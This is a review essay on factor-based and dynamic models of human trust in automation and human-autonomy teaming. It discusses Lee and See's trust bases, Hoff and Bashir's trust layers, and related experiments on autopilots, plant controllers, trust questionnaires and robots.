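# Factor-based and dynamic models of trust in human-autonomy teaming

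## Trust, reliance and the two kinds of model

Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, took up trust in automation because operators often misjudge automatic systems. Some leave failing equipment running, and others refuse to use equipment that works. Human-autonomy teaming is the newer name for work in which people and autonomous systems depend on each other to reach a common goal. Two kinds of model describe trust in this work: factor-based models, which sort the causes of trust into categories, and dynamic models, which track how trust changes from one event to the next.

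For example, an autopilot may be flying a small two-seat aircraft towards a runway while a safety pilot on board has a switch that disengages it and returns manual control. An error so close to the ground leaves little room for recovery, so the pilot has to keep deciding whether to let the autopilot land. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews flights of this kind from 2021 to 2023, in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. The test pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch when the risk seemed high, as in take-off and landing, but not during taxi and cruise. The crew rated their trust numerically only afterwards, from video and flight data, so there is no record of what the pilot would have reported at the time.

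The hovering hand could mean several things. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), the starting point for much of the later work, borrows a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein that helps to separate them. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. The pilot may believe that the autopilot has held the centreline on earlier landings and that today's crosswind is no worse. The attitude is the pilot's overall judgement, based partly on feeling, that the autopilot will bring the aircraft down safely. The intention might be to let the autopilot land unless the nose drops suddenly. The behaviour is what the pilot does with the switch. Trust here is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act.

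Reliance depends on more than trust. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation combine with trust to form the intention to use it, and an operator who intends to use it may still lack the time to switch it on. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may take over to practise a landing, and one who doubts it may leave it engaged because the radio and engine gauges need attention. Reliance also comes in degrees, as when an operator holds a hand just above the switch. Lee and See acknowledge that they treat it as a choice between engaging and disengaging for simplicity.

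### Attitude or willingness

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. The main rival definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Mayer and colleagues had people in mind, and they limit the definition to trustees whom the trustor sees as acting with volition, so it is unclear whether it covers an autopilot.

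Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, compare the two definitions and read the first as an attitude and the second as an intention. In their example, a driver may say that a car navigation system finds the best route in rush hour but still take the usual road. They rename the attitude perceived trustworthiness, and on their account the driver weighs it against perceived risk to form an intention to trust.

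This reconciliation is useful, but it makes the 1995 paper look somewhat tidier than it is. Mayer and colleagues do compare trust with perceived risk, and say that a person takes the risk if trust exceeds it. This is an early version of what later authors call a trust threshold. But Mayer and colleagues compare trust itself with the risk, and the outcome is an act. Wisniewski and colleagues get their version by inserting "perceived trustworthiness" in brackets after "trust" when they quote the sentence. Mayer and colleagues also once call trust "such an attitude". The two definitions are probably closer in practice than the labels suggest.

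The choice of definition still changes what a study measures. Suppose gusts pick up late in the approach and the pilot takes over, but the pilot's opinion of the autopilot hasn't changed. A questionnaire about that opinion would show no change in trust. A researcher who defines trust as willingness to rely on the autopilot would record a fall, and would list wind as a factor that affects trust. A researcher who counts disengagements would also record a fall, but would have recorded the same fall if the pilot had only wanted to practice flying manually. Over a whole flight, the three methods could produce three different curves for trust.

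Wisniewski and colleagues therefore recommend different measures for the attitude and the intention. A question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures the attitude. Use of the system can stand in for the intention, but only if the experimenter has controlled for workload, configuration errors and other outside influences. There is some evidence that the two measures diverge. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, cite an experiment by Chien and colleagues with a planner that proposed new routes for an uncrewed aircraft. When participants could see the reason for a proposed change, their compliance doubled, and an earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. If the experimenters had measured only compliance, they might well have reported a large gain in trust.

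*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) adopts Lee and See's definition of trust and objects to reducing trust to reliance or compliance. It also argues that research on single decisions under risk misses how trust develops over many interactions and affects cooperation more broadly. Using "trust" only for the attitude does not settle this second objection, but it allows for a pilot who trusts the autopilot and still takes over.

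### How well trust fits the machine

More trust is better only if the machine is trustworthy. Trustworthiness is what the machine can do in the given situation, and it is a matter of degree. Lee and See use four further terms for how well a person's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from the flight tests.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
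|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | What the machine can in fact do in the given situation | The autopilot lands well in light wind and badly in a strong crosswind |
| Calibration | The match between a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness | The pilot expects a good landing in light wind and gets one |
| Resolution | How finely trust distinguishes between levels of trustworthiness | A large improvement in the landing software raises the pilot's trust a lot, and a small one raises it a little |
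| Functional specificity | How far trust attaches to particular functions or modes | The pilot trusts the autopilot in cruise but not in the last seconds before touchdown |
| Temporal specificity | How closely trust follows changes in trustworthiness over time | Trust drops when ice blocks a sensor and returns once the ice has gone |

Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. A person whose trust is about right on average can still have poor resolution, meaning that their trust hardly changes while the machine's capability varies widely. Lee and See report laboratory evidence for functional specificity. A fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. They expect poor temporal specificity to make reliance unstable, because trust then lags behind changes in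 the machine's capability. An operator may go on relying on a machine that has deteriorated and then avoid it after it has been repaired.

Good calibration does not guarantee good joint performance. The National Academies committee points to conflicting results on this, and quotes Chiou and Lee's (2021) explanation that calibration makes no difference where the person's performance and the machine's are highly correlated. Knowing when the autopilot will do badly is of little use to a pilot who does badly in the same conditions. It can also be reasonable to rely on a machine that does a task worse than a person would, if doing so frees the person for something more important.

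Wisniewski and colleagues object instead that calibration leaves out risk. A driver may judge the navigation system accurately but underrate their own sense of direction, and so follow the system when they should not. Wisniewski and colleagues would therefore call trust appropriate when the person makes the decision they should. That seems a better test of the decision, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the driver misjudged the machine, which calibration in Lee and See's sense shows directly.

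Misuse and disuse are failures of reliance. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. Their third term, abuse, is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. By their account, its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

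Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose the condition arises on one approach in 1,000, and a warning detects it every time but also sounds on 1 percent of safe approaches. The pilot would hear about ten false warnings for every true one, and might understandably start to ignore the warning, which would be disuse.

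Overtrust makes misuse more likely, and distrust makes disuse more likely, but in both cases the attitude and the behavior can occur separately. For example, an overloaded pilot may rely on an autopilot they do not trust at all.

### Teammate or tool

Lee and See wrote about automation, while much of the more recent work refers to autonomy and teams. In another review titled *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) define human-autonomy teaming as humans working interdependently with autonomous agents toward a common goal. The agents must have some degree of self-government and a role of their own. McNeese, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, counts 76 empirical studies that meet similar criteria. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* is stricter, reserving "teaming" for collaboration with maximal interdependence and an element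 of social bonding.

Lyons and colleagues ask what changes when automation becomes autonomy. Automation performs a narrow, preprogrammed task, while autonomy can make decisions independently of human control and may respond to situations it was not designed for. They contrast two machines to which a pilot might entrust their life. The pilot treats an advanced autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls, and sets a heading much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. Lyons and colleagues believe this difference is real, but they also write that the line between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder", because all such machines are deterministic. The two claims are consistent only if the difference lies mainly in the person, which is more or less their position. They think close cooperation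 with a drone wingman would draw on social habits that using an autopilot does not.

Not everyone accepts the idea of AI as a teammate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as an extension of its user. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, sides with Engelbart and prefers the word "supertool". *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) looks for a middle way in the bond between military handlers and their dogs, but warns that AI systems are not agents, "at least, not yet", and that handlers should not give them undue moral weight.

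The experiments are also disputed. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) finds that experimental studies interpret interdependence and complementary abilities in different ways. The studies least clearly meet the definition's requirement that people perceive the AI as a teammate, which is one of the main differences between teaming and using a tool. The paper raises the question of whether researchers overuse the term. The National Academies committee adds that most of the literature assumes a shared goal, which may not hold in fast-changing or adversarial conditions.

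The aircraft on approach is a borderline case. Wang and colleagues describe modern autopilots as partners that complement the human operator, and the system in their tests could taxi, take off, cruise and land. But Lyons and colleagues use an autopilot as their example of a tool. The National Academies committee notes that team members do not have complete control over one another, whereas the safety pilot can switch this system off. On the stricter definitions, the flights look more like supervised automation than teamwork. Models of trust can apply in either case, since Lee and See's definition requires only an agent, a goal, uncertainty and a person with something to lose.

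### What each kind of model offers

A factor-based model lists and groups the causes of trust, without an equation for how trust changes over time. It is meant to explain trust by category. Lee and See group the information on which trust rests into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). Hoff and Bashir group the sources of variation in trust into dispositional (the person's lasting tendencies), situational (the present circumstances) and learned (experience or knowledge of the system). If the safety pilot takes over at 200 feet, an analyst using such a model asks which kind of cause was responsible. Perhaps the pilot did not understand why the nose dropped, or the wind was strong, or an earlier landing had gone badly. Knowing the category also helps the analyst choose a remedy, since a clearer display might help in the first case but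 would do little about the wind.

A dynamic model makes present trust depend on earlier trust and on what has happened since, and it is meant to predict how trust changes over time. Given the pilot's trust at the start of the approach and the events on the way down, it should predict how much trust remains at 200 feet, how far a sudden drop of the nose lowers it, and how many uneventful landings it takes to recover. With a trust threshold added, it should also predict when the pilot will take over. Some dynamic models are equations. Others are diagrams with a feedback loop, such as the one Lee and See's review includes alongside its three categories. In their loop, an operator who does not trust a machine tends not to use it, learns little about what it can do, and so has little reason to trust it more. Two pilots who differ only slightly at first could therefore diverge until one leaves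 every landing to the autopilot and the other flies every landing by hand.

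## Performance, process and purpose

In Lee and See's feedback loop, trust changes with what the operator learns about the machine. They call this information the basis of trust, meaning whatever informs a person about an agent's ability to achieve that person's goals. They sort it into performance, process and purpose, three categories they take from Lee and Moray (1992).

Performance is "the current and historical operation of the automation", including its reliability, predictability and ability. It is specific to a task. For an autopilot, performance information includes its record of past landings and whether it is holding the centreline now.

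Process is the degree to which "the algorithms of the automation are appropriate for the ..." and serve the operator's goals. A pilot who knows how the autopilot corrects for a crosswind has process information. A pilot who bases trust on this information trusts the autopilot itself rather than any particular thing it has done.

Purpose is how far the operator is using the automation "within the realm of the designers' intent". It also covers the designers' reasons for building the machine, which operators often can't know unless the designers tell them. An operator may approve of those reasons and still use the machine outside the designers' intent, as when a pilot uses the autopilot in a stronger wind than the designers had planned for.

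### Where the three bases come from

Lee and See match their categories with older accounts of trust between people. Mayer and colleagues name three characteristics that make a person trustworthy: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the skills that let the person have an effect in some domain. Integrity is adherence to principles the trustor finds acceptable, and benevolence is the extent to which the person's motives agree with the trustor's. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), who studied close relationships, describe a partner's predictability, then dependability, a judgement about the partner's character, and finally faith that the partner can be relied on in situations that haven't yet arisen. Shoshana Zuboff (1988) found something similar among industrial operators adapting to computer control.

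| Basis | Question about the machine | Mayer and colleagues | Rempel and colleagues | Zuboff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What does it do? | Ability | Predictability | Trial-and-error experience |
| Process | How does it work? | Integrity | Dependability | Understanding |
| Purpose | Why did someone build it? | Benevolence | Faith | Leap of faith |

The accounts agree less closely than these rows suggest. Lee and See sort the terms of 14 earlier accounts under their three headings, and five of those accounts have nothing under process, only some version of ability and intention. The sorting also takes judgement. For example, Lee and See include predictability in their definition of performance, but put it under process when it appears in a 1967 account by Jennings.

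Purpose is the hardest of the three to apply to machines. Loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people, but Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own. They argue that a machine instead embodies the intentions of its designers. If they are right, a pilot who has faith in an autopilot is mostly trusting the people who made it. Lee and See add that people may still attribute motives to a machine, especially if it talks.

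Integrity also matches process only loosely, because it means keeping to good principles when it would be easier not to. Software follows its rules whether they are good or bad, so the operator has to ask whether the rules suit the situation.

### Inferences from one basis to another

Operators rarely have all three kinds of information, and they infer the rest. A pilot who watches the autopilot land smoothly in gusts may conclude that its software handles gusts well, which is an inference from performance to process. If the pilot then learns that the software abandons a landing at the first sign that it may be unsafe, he or she may conclude that the designers put safety ahead of punctuality, which is an inference from process to purpose. Operators also reason in the other direction, from purpose to process to performance. A pilot who reads in a manual that the designers had short runways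 in mind may infer that the autopilot descends steeply and therefore lands in a short distance.

Lee and See expect trust to suffer when correspondence or coherence is poor. Correspondence is poor when what the operator inferred does not match what the machine does, as would happen if the aircraft in the last example floated halfway down the runway. Coherence is poor when the operator's inferences do not fit each other. Suppose the manual stresses caution, but the pilot discovers that the software will continue an approach with a failed sensor. The pilot would then have a reason to trust the autopilot less, even if every landing so far had been perfect. Lee and See again cite evidence about people, in this case Gabarro's (1978) finding that trust in managers suffered particularly badly when their actions did not fit the intentions they conveyed.

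They also predict that trust can be fragile when it rests on a single basis and robust when it rests on several. For example, if a pilot knows only that an autopilot has landed well in the past, a bad landing counts against the pilot's only reason to trust it. A pilot who also understands the software and its intended use has other reasons for trust, and may be able to explain the bad landing.

Lee and See also claim that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. This can conflict with their first claim, that trust is more fragile when it has fewer bases. If an operator knows a machine's purpose and nothing else, the first claim suggests that the operator's trust is fragile, but the second suggests that it is fairly secure.

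Support for both claims comes from research on trust between people by McKnight and colleagues (1998) and by Rempel and colleagues. Lee and See use the claims to explain why trust in automation has looked robust in some studies and fragile in others. Their explanation is plausible, but a direct test would need two groups of operators who trust the same machine equally. One group would know only the machine's record, and the other would also know how it works and what it is for. The experimenter would then introduce a fault and see which group's trust fell further.

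Even if the prediction is right, robust trust is not always desirable. A pilot with three good reasons to trust an autopilot may be slow to notice that it has deteriorated. This would be poor temporal specificity, in the previous section's terms.

### One abrupt manoeuvre, read three ways

Suppose an autopilot has flown 20 smooth approaches with the same pilot on board. On the next approach, it banks sharply at 300 feet, levels the wings and lands safely. How much the pilot trusts the autopilot afterwards would depend heavily on how they interpret the sharp bank.

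In terms of performance, the manoeuvre is one rough approach in 21, or just under 5 percent. A pilot who judges the autopilot only by this count should trust it a little less on approach and about as much as before in cruise. More smooth approaches should restore the lost trust. If the pilot had seen only two earlier approaches, the rate would be one in three, and trust should fall much further.

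What the manoeuvre shows about process depends on what caused it. If the pilot saw a bird ahead and realises that the software steered around it, trust may well rise, because the pilot has learned that the autopilot can detect and avoid an obstacle. If there was nothing to avoid, the pilot may suspect that the software reacted to a false signal. Trust should then fall by more than the count justifies, and it may also fall in cruise, because the autopilot uses the same sensors there. Smooth landings would restore trust slowly, while a convincing explanation might restore it at once.

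The pilot may instead consider the system's purpose. The pilot may recall that the designers built the system to fly with or without anyone on board, and so gave little weight to comfort. A sharp bank is then consistent with the design, and the pilot may still trust the autopilot to land the aircraft but not to carry a nervous passenger. Or the pilot may learn that the designers never intended it for approaches in gusty wind. Trust should then fall for that use and stay the same for others. In the worst case, the pilot concludes that the manufacturer knew of a fault and concealed it. Trust in the whole system could then collapse, including trust in functions that have always worked.

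So the same two seconds of flight could produce a small fall in trust, a rise, or a collapse. An investigator can use the three categories to decide what to ask the pilot, but not to predict which interpretation the pilot will adopt or how far trust will move. Almost any change in a single trust rating would fit one of the interpretations after the fact, so a test of the framework has to measure the pilot's beliefs about performance, process and purpose separately. There is some evidence that such ratings behave differently. Lee and See report that in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, changes in the system's performance showed up most in ratings of performance, while the presence of a fault mattered most for ratings of process.

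### Whether the bases come in a fixed order

Rempel and colleagues proposed that trust between partners rests first on predictability, later on dependability, and on faith only once the relationship has matured. Bonnie Muir, who adapted their account to machines, expected operators' trust to develop in the same order. Muir and Moray (1996) tested this with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and reportedly found the opposite. Faith was the best predictor of operators' overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability.

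Lee and See attribute the result to what the operators knew. The operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had much experience running it, so they began with a high level of trust based on purpose. Zuboff's operators, by contrast, began with trial and error. Lee and See conclude that the three bases are levels of abstraction, not stages of development, and that trust develops according to the information available. This account fits both findings but no longer predicts a fixed order. An experimenter could still test its prediction about information by giving some operators a description of the machine's purpose and others a log of its past runs.

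Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with a reprogrammed version of the plant. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba had to heat milk to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. The plant recirculated milk that was too cool and discarded milk that was too hot. The students adjusted the heating by hand and could run the pump manually or leave it on automatic.

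Each student ran nine versions of the plant, which combined three kinds of pump with three kinds of display. The pump followed commands exactly, pumped 10 percent too much, or varied at random. The display showed the pump rate accurately, 10 percent too high, or with random error. After every run, the students rated the pump for predictability, dependability, faith and several other qualities, and rated their overall trust in it. The analysis tested which quality best predicted overall trust at each stage.

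Dependability best predicted trust at the start of the experiment and through most of what followed. Jieun Lee found much the same in a second version of the experiment with engineering students, but faith became the best predictor during training among those who felt they understood all the parts of the plant. In a driving-simulator study with partly automated cars, dependability again best predicted initial trust. These results support neither Rempel's order nor the reverse.

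However, they probably do not settle the matter. Twelve participants are more than the original experiment had, but few for ranking three qualities that people tend to rate alike. Jieun Lee calculated that ten participants would be enough to detect an association between faith and overall trust as strong as the original one, but it is harder to show that dependability predicts trust better than faith does.

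The dependability question was how far the operator could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking about trust itself. The answers should therefore track overall trust. The question also did not concern how the pump works, so although Lee and See match dependability with process, the replication does not show that the students' early trust rested on knowledge of the algorithm.

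Jieun Lee suggests that people's attitudes have changed as automation has become more familiar since the 1980s, and points out that the newer participants used the automatic pump more. This explanation may be right, but the country and the participants had also changed, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

### Whether the bases separate in questionnaires

If performance, process and purpose are distinct, people's answers about them should form three clusters. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) tested this and compared two widely used questionnaires that supposedly measure the same thing.

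Jian and colleagues (2000) built their questionnaire without a theory of trust. They asked people to describe trust and distrust and to judge how similar related words were, and from the answers they derived 12 items, some about trust and some about distrust. Chancey and colleagues (2017) started from Lee and See's framework and relabelled three parts of an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor. Perceived reliability became performance, perceived understandability became process, and faith became purpose.

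In four experiments, 129 undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring engine gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm system. Yamani and colleagues analysed the data with confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical method that checks whether the items intended to measure one thing rise and fall together. Because the students gave ratings on more than one trial, the researchers used the multilevel version, which separates differences between people from changes within the same person.

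Both questionnaires had their intended structure. Chancey's items formed three factors, for performance, process and purpose, and Jian's formed two, for trust and distrust. But the two questionnaires were only weakly related. Jian's trust factor predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects, and the distrust factor predicted none. Yamani and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of arguing from Lee and See's theory and then measuring trust with Jian's scale. They also advise against reverse-scoring the distrust items and adding all the items into one score.

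The choice of questionnaire changed the conclusions of some of the four experiments. In one, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust on Jian's scale than students who did two, while Chancey's scale showed no difference. In another, a heavier task load lowered trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's.

"Distrust" also means something different here than in the previous section. Lee and See use it to mean too little trust, so nobody can overtrust and distrust the same function at once. In Jian's questionnaire it means wariness, and a person can be both confident in a machine and wary of it, as in the motto "trust but verify". The distrust factor may also partly reflect wording, since negatively phrased items often cluster together regardless of their subject.

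One of the four experiments gives some evidence that performance, process and purpose are separate bases of trust. The alarm was 70 percent reliable throughout. When the tracking task became harder, students gave the alarm lower ratings for performance and process, but their ratings for purpose did not change. If the three sets of items measured a single general impression, all three ratings should have fallen together.

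The same result is also a reason to interpret the ratings cautiously, because the students' ratings of the alarm's performance depended partly on how busy they were, even though the alarm had not become any less reliable. The three sets of answers also overlap a good deal. Chancey and colleagues reported an internal consistency of 0.97 (the maximum is 1) for their whole scale, so people who gave high ratings on one basis probably tended to do so on the others.

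Yamani and colleagues also describe an analysis by Chancey in which false alarms affected compliance through performance, then process, then purpose. This order suggests that people infer how a machine works from what it does, and its purpose from how it works, but a statistical model of questionnaire answers can't show the order in which people drew their conclusions. All of this evidence comes from students using one simple kind of alarm, with faults that occurred at random. Pilots, who can often trace a fault to a cause, might distinguish the three bases of trust more sharply.

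### Process as algorithm and process as interaction

Muir's questions about "process" were about dependability, while Chancey's were about understandability. Heron and Lau (2026) use the word in a third sense in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, which is about conversational robots. They conclude that trust emerges from the "process" of interaction, meaning how the robot and the person get on while they work together.

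In their pilot study, 29 participants each worked with a small talking robot on a puzzle about a missing laboratory robot. The responsive version of the robot offered help when it inferred that the person was stuck or frustrated, and added encouragement. The neutral version mostly answered direct questions and checked in briefly after long silences. No human controlled either version. Heron and Lau left five sessions out of their main analysis because speech recognition had failed in more than 60 percent of the exchanges, leaving 14 people with the responsive robot and 10 with the neutral one.

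Trust was higher with the responsive robot than with the neutral one on two questionnaires, both scored from 0 to 100. The averages were 67 and 39 on the questionnaire that focuses on how the interaction felt, and 77 and 59 on the one that focuses on how well the robot performed. Accuracy on the puzzles was 66 percent with the responsive robot and 60 percent with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heron and Lau infer that the quality and tone of the interaction shaped trust more than success at the task did.

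The sample is small. Restoring the five failed sessions to the analysis reduces the responsive robot's estimated advantage from about 15 and 13 points on the two questionnaires to about 7 on both, and the range of plausible values then includes zero. Assignment was only partly random, because people who replaced absentees took whichever session came next.

The responsive robot was also more useful, which further complicates the comparison. Its guidance was helpful in 84 percent of exchanges, against 68 percent for the neutral robot, and it made fewer unhelpful contributions. On the one puzzle that nobody could solve without the robot, 9 of 14 people succeeded with the responsive version and 3 of 10 with the neutral one. This difference is not statistically reliable with so few people, but the result is not good evidence that the robots performed equally well either. In Lee and See's terms,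 some of the extra trust may have rested on performance.

Whatever its cause, the result provides little evidence about process in Lee and See's sense, because Heron and Lau did not vary what people knew about the robot's software. Lee and See do count openness, the willingness to give and receive ideas, as part of process, and a responsive robot arguably has more of it. But they discuss manners and emotional reactions mainly in their account of how people take in information, which they treat separately from the three bases. An autopilot that apologised for a sharp bank might regain some of the pilot's trust without explaining why the aircraft had banked.

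## Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Two pilots who know the same things about an autopilot can still trust it to different degrees, and the same pilot may trust it more on a quiet morning than at the end of a long day. Performance, process and purpose alone do not explain these differences, because the information about the machine is the same in each case. Hoff and Bashir (2015) tried to explain this variation in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*.

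Hoff and Bashir systematically reviewed research from January 2002 to June 2013. They included only papers that reported an experiment in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and in which the experimenters measured how trust or trust-related behaviour varied with another variable. They found 101 such papers, containing 127 eligible studies.

This rule excludes accident reports and surveys of people who never used the system in question, but it admits studies that recorded only behaviour, such as how often people obeyed an alarm. Some of the evidence behind the model is therefore about reliance and only indirectly about trust as an attitude.

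Hoff and Bashir sorted the findings into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's "overall tendency to trust automation, independent of context or a specific system". Situational trust depends on the circumstances of a particular interaction, including the person's state of mind. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience relevant to a particular system.

Hoff and Bashir write that their analysis of 127 studies "revealed" the dispositional, situational and learned layers of trust, but the layers are older than the review. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to AI tools for programmers, traces them to Marsh and Dibben (2003), who had already identified the same three components. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) traces the dispositional layer to what Mayer and colleagues called propensity, a person's general readiness to trust others.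 Hoff and Bashir's dispositional layer covers only trust in automation, so someone who is wary of strangers could still score high on it. The 127 studies seem to have filled in existing categories. Those categories may still be good, but the review is not independent evidence that trust divides naturally into three.

### Dispositional trust

Hoff and Bashir's dispositional factors are culture, age, gender and personality. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) summarizes some of the findings on these factors. Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids. Extroverts were more likely to trust, and people with neurotic personalities were less likely. Intuitive types, who attend more to patterns than to concrete details, were more trusting than sensing types, who attend more to the details.

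In other findings, older adults tended to have better calibrated trust in decision aids, and a picture of a human expert on the screen swayed them less. Women and men responded differently to flattery and to the machine's style of communication. A designer could use these results, but they do not show that one group trusts automation more than another. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) cautions that researchers have yet to identify consistent patterns.

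Age is also hard to isolate as a dispositional factor. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2017) compared young adults, military personnel and older adults across several kinds of consumer technology. In any such comparison, the older participants have also lived with different machines, so a difference between the groups could come from experience rather than age.

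Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured propensity to trust automation directly, with a six-item questionnaire that 17 US Army aviators completed before the trials. The aviators, who averaged about 2,190 flight hours, then completed four five-minute trials on a desktop simulation. In each trial they monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time, with automation available for all four tasks. After each trial, they completed Jian's checklist about the automation they had just used.

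Aviators with a higher propensity to trust reported more trust afterwards. Each extra point on the propensity questionnaire was associated with about 1.4 extra points on the checklist. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and scores among aviators with the same propensity still had a standard deviation of about 10 points. Ranes and colleagues also used the checklist's total score, which combines trust and distrust, a practice that Yamani and colleagues advise against. The study is modest evidence that disposition matters and leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

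Disposition may be less useful for predicting how people react to a failure. The National Academies committee notes that when highly reliable automation fails, people tend to split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group, and that predisposition to trust does not explain the split well. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) addresses the related problem of using personal characteristics to predict how a person's trust changes over time.

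### Situational trust

Situational trust depends on external and internal factors. External factors include task difficulty, workload and risk. Internal factors are characteristics of the person that change with context. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* lists self-confidence, domain expertise and mood. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) adds attentional capacity, and mentions stress, lack of sleep and boredom as influences on drivers.

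External circumstances can change trust even when the machine stays the same. Pedestrians, for example, generally expressed more trust in automated vehicles at crossings with traffic signals than elsewhere. Internal factors are harder to treat as simple causes because trust can also affect them. Monotonous automated driving tires the driver, which may alter trust, and a driver who trusts the car a great deal may pay less attention to the road.

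Researchers have tried to measure situational trust as it changes. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), participants began with either too much or too little trust in a car that could ask them to take over. They then experienced the system at three levels of accuracy and answered six questions about their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect of accuracy on their ratings did not detectably depend on their initial trust (p = 0.77). The two groups differed modestly on the first question (p = 0.045) and did not differ significantly on four of the others. Participants' initial trust seems to have had a fairly small effect on how they rated the system in the moment.

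However, this experiment varied the system's accuracy. In Hoff and Bashir's model, people learn about a system from its performance, so the ratings may have reflected learned trust as much as situational trust. The questionnaire measures trust *in* a situation, which is not quite the same as trust that arises *from* it.

An experimenter has to hold the machine constant and change the circumstances to isolate situational trust. The alarm experiment that Yamani and colleagues analysed did this, and some of the students' ratings of the alarm fell when their other task became harder. A pilot struggling with the radio and a crosswind might likewise report less trust in an autopilot that is working exactly as it did an hour earlier.

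### Learned trust before and during use

Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust into initial and dynamic learned trust. Initial learned trust comes from what a person knows before using the system. According to *Trust Calibration in IDEs*, this includes experience with similar systems, the reputation of the brand and insight into the technology. Dynamic learned trust develops while the person uses the system. For example, a pilot who has read good reports of an autopilot has some initial learned trust. If the autopilot then makes three rough landings, the pilot's dynamic learned trust should fall.

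Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) studied trust across this division in *More Than a Feeling*. Their 28 participants met a humanoid household robot for the first time and rated their trust in it after watching a short demonstration. The robot then drove towards each person twice, and the person said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable. Participants rated their trust again after each approach. They believed that the robot was acting by itself, but a hidden operator controlled it.

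Average trust rose from 5.10 out of 7 before the first approach to 5.34 after it and 5.54 after the second. Miller and colleagues also measured each person's propensity to trust automation, anxiety just before the encounter and general attitude towards robots. The correlations between these measures and trust also changed.

| Measured beforehand | Initial trust | After first approach | After second approach |
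|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety at the time | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| Negative attitude towards robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |

Propensity and anxiety appear to affect trust less as people gain experience, as one would expect if dynamic learned trust gradually becomes more important. Initial trust statistically accounted for the link between propensity and trust after the first approach. This is consistent with disposition shaping initial trust, which in turn shapes later trust.

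But the negative attitude did not fade, so experience does not replace all of a person's initial dispositions. The sample is also too small to be confident that any one correlation declined. Two short approaches without an error give people very little to learn from, and an error such as bumping into someone would have made for a stronger test of the model.

The experiment also shows that the line between initial and dynamic trust depends partly on the experimenter's choice. Miller and colleagues measured "initial" trust after the demonstration, when participants had already seen some of what the robot could do. Similar cases are common in aviation, where a pilot may watch another crew use the autopilot, or spend ten hours with it in a simulator, before first using it in flight. The simulator hours would count as experience of use for some purposes and as preparation for others, so researchers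 should state which event they treat as the start of use.

### Whether trust turns into reliance

Hoff and Bashir's model also covers how trust affects reliance. As *Trust Calibration in IDEs* describes it, a person starts with a strategy for how much to rely on the system. This strategy affects how they work with the system and therefore how well the work goes. After seeing the results, the person adjusts their dynamic learned trust and then relies on the system more or less. Factors unrelated to trust can also change reliance, both before and during use.

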